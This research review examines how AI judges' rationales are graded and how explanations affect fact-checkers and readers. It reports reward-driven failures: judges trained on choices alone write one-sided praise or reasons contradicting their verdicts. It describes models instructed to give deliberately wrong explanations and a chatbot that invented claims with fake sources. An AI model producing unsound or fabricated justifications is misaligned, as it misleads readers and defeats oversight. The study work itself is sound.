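Here *H* is the list of human reasons, *m*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. The score is higher when the matching reasons are nearer the top of the judge's list. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge found two of them. If those two are first and third on its list, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

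*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a milder rule. A correct choice always earns 1, and a passing rationale adds a bonus, λ, of at most 1. Leaving aside penalties for badly formatted answers, the rules compare as follows:

| Choice and rationale | Choice only | Pass required | Multiplied | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, good reasons | 1 | 1 | up to 1 | 1 + λ |
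| Right choice, bad reasons | 1 | 0 | 0 or close to it | 1 |
| Wrong choice, good reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong choice, bad reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the reward in *SEVA*, none of these rules gives credit for good reasons behind a wrong choice. The researchers had practical grounds for this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to make choices that contradicted its reasons. In the study with the bonus, extending it to wrong choices lowered accuracy.

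Training on choices alone can make a judge more accurate and its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues obtained these results for Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3:

| Training | Correct choices | Spurious correctness | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Reward for the choice only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Reward only if the rationale passes | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

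The smaller Qwen3-8B did not deteriorate in the same way. After training on choices alone, its spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3, but rose by one or two points on the other two benchmarks. Requiring a passing rationale reduced the HelpSteer3 rate to 34.6%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in rationale consistency. On HelpSteer3, it rose from 25% to 37% with their combined reward and fell to 21% when they rewarded only the choice. They also tested the judges on 207 pairs of creative writing that different annotators had assessed. There, the combined reward raised consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while rewarding only the choice lowered it to 16.8%. The judge trained with the combined reward seems to have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. On unfamiliar material, the combined reward mainly kept the judge's reasons from getting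 worse.

The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1, another language model, label faults in the judges' reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. That share rose to 62% after training on choices alone and fell to 0.05% after training with the combined reward. A judge can easily write one-sided praise for whichever answer it has picked, and a reward for the choice alone does not discourage this.

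Judges trained on their reasons were also more useful for training other models. A model trained with Lai and colleagues' 14B judges averaged 61.7 on later tests when the judge's reward had required a passing rationale, and 59.4 when it had not. With the 8B judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6, though the rationale requirement led to a lower score on one instruction-following test (26.9, compared with 30.3 without it). Wang and colleagues report gains of 7 points in creative writing and 2 points on difficult prompts, but the confidence intervals for difficult prompts overlapped.

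### Whether better reasons caused the gains

In each of these comparisons, the researchers changed the reward but kept the starting model and the training procedure the same, so the new reward very probably caused the improvement. It is much less certain that the reward worked by making the judge's reasons sounder.

A reward based on reference rationales contains more information than a reward for the choice because it reflects what people, or Gemini 3 Pro, considered important in each pair. A judge could learn from this which faults matter and choose better, even if the reasons it writes do not determine its choices.

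Scoring the reasons also makes the reward vary more. In Wang and colleagues' method, the judge makes several attempts at the same pair and learns from the differences between their rewards. If it chooses correctly every time, a reward for the choice alone is the same for every attempt, and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Scores for the reasons still differ, so the judge learns from more of its training data. One could test how much this matters by scoring each rationale against human reasons from an unrelated pair. If the gains remained, the quality of the reasons could not explain them.

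*Judging the Justification* comes closest to isolating the effect. Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and scored the rationales without any reference. The score combines three parts:

- soundness, which is whether the statements are supported and follow from one another
- coverage, which is whether they address the differences that matter
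- decision support, which is whether the verified statements are enough to establish the choice

The overall score is the cube root of the product of its parts, so high scores on the other parts can't make up for a very low one. When all eight judgments were correct, the researchers paired the best rationale with the worst and trained a judge to prefer the better one. Both rationales had the same verdict, so the judge could not learn to tell them apart by verdict.

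They then measured how often a judge chose the correct answer regardless of which came first. Adding these pairs to training on choices alone raised that share from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. The trained judge also recovered more of the human reasons in HelpSteer3, although it had never trained on them. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons, but it isn't conclusive. The roughly 3,000 extra pairs also gave the judge more training data. Some of the better rationales presumably came from GPT-4o, so the judge may have benefited from imitating a stronger model. Training on the same judgments with the "better" one picked at random would help separate these effects.

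Checking only whether a judge's rationale supports its verdict would not have been enough, because a judge can argue consistently for a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges in several languages, human annotators found that the rationale supported the verdict in 84.7% of cases where the verdict was correct and 86.6% of cases where it was wrong.

Sun and colleagues also changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's rationale took account of the change. For the judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of rationales that did so from 64.5% to 88.9%. They caution that even this does not show that the rationales reflect how the judge decides.

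Two other studies removed only the reward for reasons from their method. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of correct choices with flawed reasons rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, while average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 68.2%. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Accuracy and reasons thus tend to improve together. Sounder reasons may lead to better choices, or a more informative reward may improve both.

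*EnGRICH* also includes a less favourable result for the reward that Wang and colleagues designed. A judge based on Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9% accuracy with either that reward or one for the choice only. A judge based on Gemma 3 12B averaged 66.6% with their reward and 67.4% with the choice-only reward. The comparison was uneven because their reward needs human reasons, which only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had. Nearly equal accuracy from a fifth of the data could even count in the reward's favour.

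### Errors planted in advance

Researchers can avoid most disputes over the reference rationale by creating the difference between the two answers themselves. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a test, with 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects. GPT-4o expanded the correct answer to each question and wrote a second answer with one planted error: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing essential condition.

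Suppose the question is when the Aldmoor Bridge opened, and the flawed answer gives 1903. A rationale passes only if it identifies the false date, so a judge that prefers the other answer because it is clearer makes the right choice but fails on its rationale. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access to the planted error, graded 100 rationales from each of seven judges, all from cases where the judge had chosen correctly.

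Of the 700 rationales, 622 passed and 78 failed, a spurious correctness rate of 11%. A human annotator reviewed all 78 failures and accepted ten, which would reduce the rate to just under 10%. The annotator also accepted all 42 passing rationales in the sample, but could see Claude's grades, which may have influenced the annotator's judgments.

Most of these questions were easy for the judges. On 245 harder ones, which at least one judge had got wrong, the rates varied widely:

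| Judge | Spurious correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 22–89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 23–77% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 0–67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 0–75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 0–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 0–43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 0–25% |

These judges now have successors, and the intervals are too wide to rank them. The rates are also hard to interpret without each judge's accuracy. GPT-4o mini appears to give better reasons than GPT-4o, but it chose correctly on only about 27% of the harder questions. Its joint score in the study is 20.3%, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

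If GPT-4o accidentally included a mistake besides the planted one, a judge that named that mistake instead would fail despite having a valid reason.

The grading still requires a language model to interpret prose. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) removes that step. It tests whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. The judge names the document and selects a reason from a fixed list of six, such as "replaced", "unsupported" or "content error". It gets credit only for naming the right document and selecting "replaced", so a program can do the scoring, although a judge could still select that reason by luck.

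## How reliable the grading of rationales is

When a rationale is written in prose, a person or an AI judge has to decide whether it passes. That grader can accept an unsound rationale because it sounds plausible, or reject a sound one because it is unusual or badly worded. Both errors distort the rate of spurious correctness. If *d* is the share of unsound rationales that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of sound ones that it wrongly fails, then

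measured *S* = *d* · *S* + *f* · (1 − *S*)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of unsound rationales and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. If half of all correct verdicts have unsound rationales, the measured rate of unsound rationales is 45%, close to the true rate. If only a tenth do, the measured rate is 17%, and more than half of the rationales the grader fails are sound.

Studies of graders seldom report both *d* and *f*. They also tend to treat human grades as correct, so they measure how closely an AI judge agrees with people but not how often those people are right.

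In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a written justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference is too small to show that justifications reduced accuracy, and there is no sign that they improved it. Three small AI judges that answered without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when shown the justification.

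Grading the reasons behind a correct answer may well be harder than grading the answer itself. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that it typically takes more ability, because the grader has to verify several intermediate steps.

### Three ways to grade

Each common method of grading has its own typical errors:

| Method | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
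|---|---|---|
| Against a reference rationale | A flawed rationale that resembles the reference | A sound reason that the reference leaves out |
| Against the evidence alone | True statements that do not establish the verdict | An inference that the evidence supports only indirectly |
| Step by step | Correct steps with a missing link between them | A sound rationale with a harmless slip |

The better-known problem with references is that grading against them rejects sound alternatives. In Ghafoor and colleagues' comparison with expert reviewers, this would have overstated the number of GPT-5's bad lines of reasoning more than fourfold. They add that telling bad lines from valid alternatives often takes an expert.

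Graders also sometimes accept faulty reasoning. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, an AI judge that scores proofs using a marking scheme. Its grade was more than a point too high for 10.8% of proofs and more than a point too low for 12.2%. Some of the overrated proofs closely followed the structure of the marking scheme. In others, ProofGrader treated a fatal error as a minor omission. For example, one proof relied on the false statement that a certain function is never negative, and ProofGrader tended to mark such statements as merely lacking a justification.

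A high correlation with human grades can hide errors of this kind. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), another automatic grader's average grades for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. The researchers still recommend that humans verify individual grades. Spurious correctness is counted from individual passes and failures, so a grader that is accurate only on average may not be good enough.

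Checking a rationale against the evidence is a fairly reliable way to grade whether the evidence supports it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI judges decided whether sources supported a search system's claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of 101 claims and with another on 80–90% of 102. One judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

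Sufficiency seems harder to grade. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared AI judges with a legal expert on whether rationales were sufficient to explain court outcomes. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, which is only fair agreement, and the AI judges often disagreed with one another about the same document. The sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

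The wording of a rationale can also influence a grader that has access to the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), AI judges assessed answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

A grader that checks a rationale step by step can make a mistake at any step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a grader under-critical when it accepts a wrong step and over-critical when it rejects a correct one. The verdict also depends on the grader's instructions. *OPV* (2025) instructs graders to count a mistaken step as correct if the solution later repairs it, and to accept a solution with the right conclusion if at least one of its approaches is sound. A grader without these instructions could reject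 the same solution.

### Flaws that models make by themselves

The most direct test of these graders uses real solutions with correct answers but faulty derivations. In *PRIME* (unrelated to PRIMEAPE), Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 18 experts label about 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering. The experts recorded whether the final answer was correct and whether the derivation was sound.

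In 16.98% of the annotated responses, the answer was correct but the derivation was flawed. This is a share of all annotated responses, so the rate among correct answers must be higher.

AI verifiers then made the same two judgments. The table shows how often they agreed with the experts:

| Verifier | On the final answer | On answer and derivation together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 90.2% | 88.1% |
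| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% |

CompassVerifier is built to check final answers, so its 15-point drop is unsurprising. The general models without extended thinking dropped almost as much, even though they were instructed to check the derivation. The general models with extended thinking dropped much less. The general models in the table now have newer successors.

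Even 88% agreement with the experts is less impressive than it looks. If the 16.98% figure holds for the benchmark itself, a verifier that judged every final answer perfectly but ignored the derivations would reach about 83%.

Wang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave conflicting verdicts across eight verification attempts. Graders should do better on ordinary solutions. The combined figure also mixes missed flaws with false alarms and includes solutions with wrong answers, so it gives neither *d* nor *f*.

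### Flaws that models plant on request

Researchers who plant a flaw in a rationale don't need experts to find one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to answer questions correctly but explain the answers wrongly, without admitting it. Their example answers "What is 2 + 2?" with 4, "because adding two and two gives five". They then gave each model the question and its own response, and asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

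The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. Across all twelve of the study's tests, there were 3,951 scored cases, or about 33 for each model on each test. The models recognised their planted flaws at these rates:

| Model | Flaws recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% |
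| DeepSeek Chat | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% |
| Mistral Large | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 47% |
| All ten | 79% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 31% to 63%.

GPT-5's low rate may not mean it is a poor grader, because a model that tries to write a wrong explanation may accidentally write a sound one, and then "no" is the right answer. Nobody outside the loop checked whether the planted flaws were real. The researchers read 20 outputs, but only to check whether they followed the format instructions.

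GPT-4o's perfect score is doubtful because the expected reply was always "yes", and a model that agrees with everything would also score 100%. In a companion test with explanations meant to be sound, the expected reply was again "yes", and GPT-4o gave it 92% of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not separate a tendency to agree from real consistency. To do so, they would have to ask the first test's question about sound explanations, which would give a false alarm rate.

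The scoring also left out cases where the model refused to write a wrong explanation (about 8% of those that reached that stage) and multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly. Leaving out those questions makes the test easier, since a grader that cannot answer a question correctly will have more trouble judging the reasoning.

The models did much worse on incomplete explanations than on wrong ones, recognising only 46% of them, when guessing would get 50%. But it is not certain that these explanations were incomplete. The study's example asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say further checks are needed, such as division by 5, but none are, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A grader that correctly called this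 explanation complete would therefore be marked wrong.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Detection rates were higher when the judge could compare a flawed explanation with an intact one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 items, mostly mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two explanations of the correct answer to each item, then made the reasoning of the better one faulty but kept its answer. This produced flaws such as "3.8 has fewer digits, so 3.8 > 3.11". The conclusion is true, but the same rule would make 3.1 greater than 3.25.

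The judges were eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They missed between about 1 and 12 flaws in 100. This is better than the 79% above, but the task was easier, because a judge only had to prefer the intact explanation and could do so without identifying the error.

In both studies, the model was instructed to write a flawed explanation. If a model makes an error unintentionally and then grades its own explanation, it may repeat the mistake and find nothing wrong. A planted flaw can also obviously contradict the answer, as in the example where two and two make five. A natural flaw that leads to a correct answer is more likely to be a missing step, or two errors that cancel out.

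Graders therefore probably detect natural flaws less often than planted ones. The results from PRIME fit this, but its problems were harder and its graders were different. A fair comparison would test the same graders on both kinds of flaw, using the same questions.

A model can recognise its own planted flaws without being reliable in general. Mancoridis and Hitzig combined all twelve tests into a consistency score and compared it with how often models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had validated. Models with higher scores repeated more of these mistakes. The association held across models, but not across medical concepts within one model.

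### Recovering the verdict from the rationale

*PRIMEAPE* tests whether a reader can tell from a rationale which verdict it is meant to support. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose answer A, answer B or a tie on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve AI judges did the same.

The researchers recovered the verdicts automatically with a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They gave the model a rationale and three statements: that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are equally good. They took the statement it rated most likely to follow as the rationale's verdict.

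On human rationales, this method recovered the annotator's choice 81–88% of the time in six of the languages, but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. In Yoruba, the model assigned "A is better" to all 13 rationales stating that B was the best in every respect, and the researchers excluded the language from the rest of this analysis.

They then tested the method on rationales written by the AI judges. Human readers saw 130 of these in each of three languages, without the original request or the answers, and identified the verdict. Two readers per language both labelled 45 of the rationales:

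| Language | Two human readers agreed | Model agreed with human readers | Model's accuracy on human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 71% | 87% |
| Norwegian | 89% | 69% | 81% |
| Urdu | 96% | 77% | 85% |

People could agree on what the AI judges' rationales meant, but the model's interpretations often differed from theirs. Across the three languages, the model agreed with the readers 72% of the time. This figure is low partly because the scoring always counted a reader's "can't tell" as a disagreement. Excluding those cases raises agreement to about 78%, which is still below the accuracy on human rationales in all three languages.

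The grading model's agreement with people also varied by which judge wrote the rationales, from 54% for Qwen3-32B to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only 24 to 39 rationales from each judge. A ranking of judges based on the model's grades could therefore partly reflect how easy their prose is for the model to read.

The model graded rationales as supporting their own verdict more often when the verdict was correct (79%) than when it was wrong (70%). Human readers found almost no difference, so the model's errors created the gap. Someone relying on the model alone might have concluded that a verdict is more likely to be correct when its rationale supports it.

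Verdict recovery can show that a rationale points to a particular conclusion, but not that the rationale is sound. The readers could not check whether an answer contained the error that a rationale described. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test for sufficiency, in which an AI judge predicts the answer to a question about an image from the rationale alone. The judge agreed with people on 83.3% of 250 cases. Its prediction matched the original model's answer in 94.3% of cases but the correct answer in only 76.4%, which means that many rationales led clearly to a wrong answer. A rationale can also pass such a test by stating its conclusion.

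### How a pass mark produced 50–69%

One of the highest published rates of spurious correctness comes from Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*. The paper reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all small models that have long had successors, and the task was question answering rather than claim verification:

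| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The rates depend on a measure called the Reasoning Integrity Score, which grades each step of a model's written-out reasoning, or trace. Three AI judges give each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong, and a majority vote decides the step's score. The trace's score is the average over all its steps, and a trace that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed.

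Whether a single wrong step fails the trace therefore depends on how many other steps there are. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. With one wrong step and the rest correct, the result would be:

| Steps in the trace | Average score | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | fails | fails | fails |
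| 4 | 0.75 | passes | fails | fails |
| 5 | 0.80 | passes | passes | fails |
| 10 | 0.90 | passes | passes | passes |

Suppose a verifier's trace has three steps: building began on the Aldmoor Bridge in 1887, 1887 is before 1900, and the bridge therefore opened before 1900. Only the last step is wrong, so the average is 0.67 and the trace fails. If the trace also includes the steps that the council approved the bridge in 1885 and that the bridge is made of granite, and the evidence confirms both, the average rises to 0.8 and the trace passes, even though the argument is no better.

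Other researchers avoid this by not averaging. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) fails a solution if any step is wrong. That rule would have failed both versions of the bridge argument, but it also fails a sound argument for one irrelevant slip.

Advani suggests that Qwen had the highest rate because it wrote more and so had more chances to make errors. That would make sense under the strict rule. If one step in ten is wrong at random, the share of traces with at least one wrong step rises from 34% with four steps to 65% with ten. Under Advani's rule, the share that fails drops from 34% to 7% with the same lengths, because a longer trace can contain more wrong steps and still pass. Under that rule, longer traces fail more often only if the error rate per step is high enough. With three steps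 in ten wrong, for example, the share that fails is 47% with five steps and 62% with ten. Qwen's extra steps may have been wrong that often, since Advani found that errors tended to occur somewhat late in the traces, but length alone doesn't explain its result.

Disagreement between the judges adds further uncertainty. Their kappa was 0.657 on 500 steps. If two judges would agree on half the steps by chance, this kappa means they agreed on about 83%. They would then disagree on at least one step in about half of all four-step traces, and changing one step from 1 to 0 is enough to fail such a trace. A majority vote removes some of these errors, but not the ones the judges share.

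AI judges may often make the same errors. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best AI judges agreed with one another (kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28). Advani used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, but the published validation does not include their agreement with human graders. Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand into types of error, of which wrong calculations were the most common, but this does not show how many sound steps the judges had wrongly marked as flawed.

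The 50–69% figure is therefore the share of correct answers whose reasoning steps averaged below 0.8 when scored by three AI judges. This is good evidence that small models often make mistakes on the way to a correct answer, but weak evidence that their reasoning was "fundamentally flawed", as the paper puts it, because one bad step in four can bring a trace below 0.8.

### A protocol for grading rationales

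The following procedure draws on these studies. None of them tested the steps together, and the evidence for each step varies.

1. **Hide whether the verdict was right.** The grader sees the claim, the evidence, the verdict and the rationale, but not the reference label. The batch must include wrong verdicts, or the grader will soon work out that they are all correct. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) separates the two tasks in this way, with an audit of the reasoning that does not see the answer key. There is only a partial test of whether hiding the label helps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four models look for wrong steps with and without the correct answer, and found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Hiding the label may therefore cost little accuracy, but the benefit is an inference from the effect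 of plausible explanations on judges.

2. **Score grounding and sufficiency separately.** The grader first checks each statement against the evidence, then asks whether the statements would establish the verdict if they were true. Ghafoor and colleagues tested this separation, and most of the lines that they rejected from GPT-5 were grounded but too weak. The automatic half of their grounding check was poor, however, and one unblinded author had to correct it. No study compared separate scores with a single overall grade.

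3. **Accept valid alternatives.** A reference rationale can help the grader, but a different reason passes if it is grounded and sufficient. Researchers have tested this step more than the others, and it changed the results greatly for all three models in the comparison with expert reviewers. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) has a useful instruction for graders, which is to match the steps of an unfamiliar method to the parts of the marking scheme that have the same logical role.

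4. **Use two annotators and have a third person settle disagreements.** The study of Chinese news claims did this for 22,000 explanations, with good agreement. Differences between annotators who mark table cells or sentences show why one person is not enough. It is an inference that the settled grades are more accurate. Two AI judges are a weaker substitute, even from different companies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 with a rubric designed by people, but in *PRIMEAPE*, judges from different model families agreed with one another about as much as judges from the same family.

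5. **Report all four combinations of verdict and rationale.** This needs no experiment, because the other rates follow from the counts by arithmetic.

For 200 invented claims, the report might look like this:

| | Rationale passes | Rationale fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | 120 | 40 |
| **Verdict wrong** | 6 | 34 |

Verdict accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The joint score is 60%, and spurious correctness is 40 out of 160, or 25%. The six wrong verdicts with passing rationales are worth rechecking, since either the grading or the reference label is probably wrong.

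A researcher can also estimate the graders' own errors by mixing in rationales that experts have already found sound or unsound. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives

*S* = (measured *S* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If the graders catch 80% of the unsound rationales and wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones, the measured 25% corrects to about 21%. This correction is also an inference, and it works only if the test rationales are as hard to grade as the real ones. If the test rationales contain planted flaws that are easier to spot than real ones, *d* will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

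## How readers and fact-checkers use AI explanations

Most people read an AI explanation to decide whether to believe a claim, not to grade the explanation. A bad explanation can harm them in two ways. It may convince them of a wrong verdict, or it may give a false reason for a correct verdict, which they then remember and use again. For example, an explanation might correctly conclude that the Aldmoor Bridge opened before 1900, but say this must be so because building began in 1887. A reader who applies the same reasoning to another bridge may get its opening date wrong.

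Researchers can measure the first harm by counting how often people follow a system when it is wrong. To measure the second, they have to keep a correct verdict fixed and change only the explanation.

### Explanations compared with search results

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanation. Accuracy was similar with both, but people worked significantly faster with explanations.

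People relied too much on wrong explanations. Their overall accuracy was about the same with explanations as with search results, so they presumably did better with explanations when the explanations were right.

To reduce this over-reliance, the researchers showed people the model's arguments both for and against the claim. People then relied less on wrong explanations, but they did not do significantly better than with the search engine. Showing search results and an explanation together was no better than showing search results alone.

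The main failure here is a wrong explanation for a wrong verdict, and the remedy, an opposing argument, is designed for that case. It can alert readers that the verdict may be wrong, but it is much less useful when the verdict is right and only the reason is bad. For the Aldmoor Bridge, the opposing argument would have to dispute a true claim, so it might show that the building date is weak evidence but also lead readers to reject a correct verdict.

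Newer models have long since succeeded the 2024 language models in the study, so it is now better evidence about readers than about models. Other experiments had similar results. *Show Me the Work* describes one in which laypeople saw a system's verdict on a news story, along with either the features that had influenced the verdict or similar examples. These explanations did not affect how true people thought the story was, but they made them more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In another experiment, written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.

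*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages, and a language model's explanation. People who had the explanations could assess the data quickly but were less likely to notice errors.

Explanations can also increase trust in incorrect answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made users rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Users relied less on incorrect answers when they were given links to sources or could see inconsistencies.

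### What professional fact-checkers need

Professionals have to defend a verdict in public, which changes what they want from a tool. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents for about an hour each in June and July 2024. The researchers asked them how they had checked a recent claim, which automated tools they used and what those tools would need to explain.

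Eight of the ten interviewees worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance. They had between two and twelve years of experience. The sample is small and all the interviews were in English, but no new themes emerged in the last two interviews.

For these professionals, finding evidence was the core of the job. They looked for primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, and compared them with one another. Automated systems tend to use secondary sources, such as news articles and Wikipedia, and assess each document separately.

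Several fact-checkers found it hard to describe how they reached a final verdict, and some mentioned instinct. But colleagues and editors reviewed their work, and at one Polish organisation the whole team had to agree before an article was published.

Human fact-checkers turn their research, which one participant called chaotic, into a series of logical steps when they write the article. A good human justification can therefore be grounded and sufficient without being completely faithful to how the fact-checker reached the verdict. It has authority because readers can repeat the check. A Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to. Another avoided paid tools because her readers could not use them.

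A label alone is quick to understand but gives readers no explanation to repeat. Many misleading claims are partly true, and a label such as "half-true" does not show which part is true. Some organisations therefore publish a verdict of one or more sentences. One Polish director said that a tool that labelled claims true or false without explanation would amount to censorship.

The right explanation also depends on the verdict. For a false claim, fact-checkers explain how they know it is false and often where the error came from. For a misleading one, they explain why the evidence does not prove what people think it proves. If they cannot verify a claim, some still publish the evidence they found and leave readers to decide.

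A label is no more useful to fact-checkers when it comes from an AI tool. An American journalist said she would click through to every source the tool cited to check that it supported the output. Adding a confidence score does not solve the problem. One participant asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author had often had papers retracted.

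Participants disagreed about whether an explanation had to be faithful to a tool's inner workings. Some would accept one that wasn't if it was easy to understand and pass on to readers. One of them wanted to show people the clues that suggest a video is fake. Others worried that the explanation might differ greatly from the actual process, and the American journalist wondered whether a tool might invent its methodology.

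Passing on convenient clues can mislead readers even when the verdict is right. If a tool correctly identifies a fake video but points to a meaningless shadow as evidence, readers may learn to distrust genuine videos with similar shadows. This risk is hypothetical, since the interviews covered what professionals want and did not test how explanations affect anyone.

### Full Fact's trial before and after publication

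In August 2026, Full Fact published a trial that tested chatbots on claims its reporters were checking. From February, the reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to several models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. OpenAI and Google have since released successors to their models.

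Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and six after it. One recorded error can cover several models. For example, four models dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026, which counts as one error. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

The companies' objections also limit what the trial shows about ordinary use. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may have had to answer without access to the picture. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels rather than the products most people use.

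Google also said that its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the results cannot show what the website would have answered before publication. In Full Fact's own second round, several models gave corrected answers that cited its articles.

In the trial, some correct answers came with false statements. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no reports of this. But it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies, linking to fake news articles as evidence.

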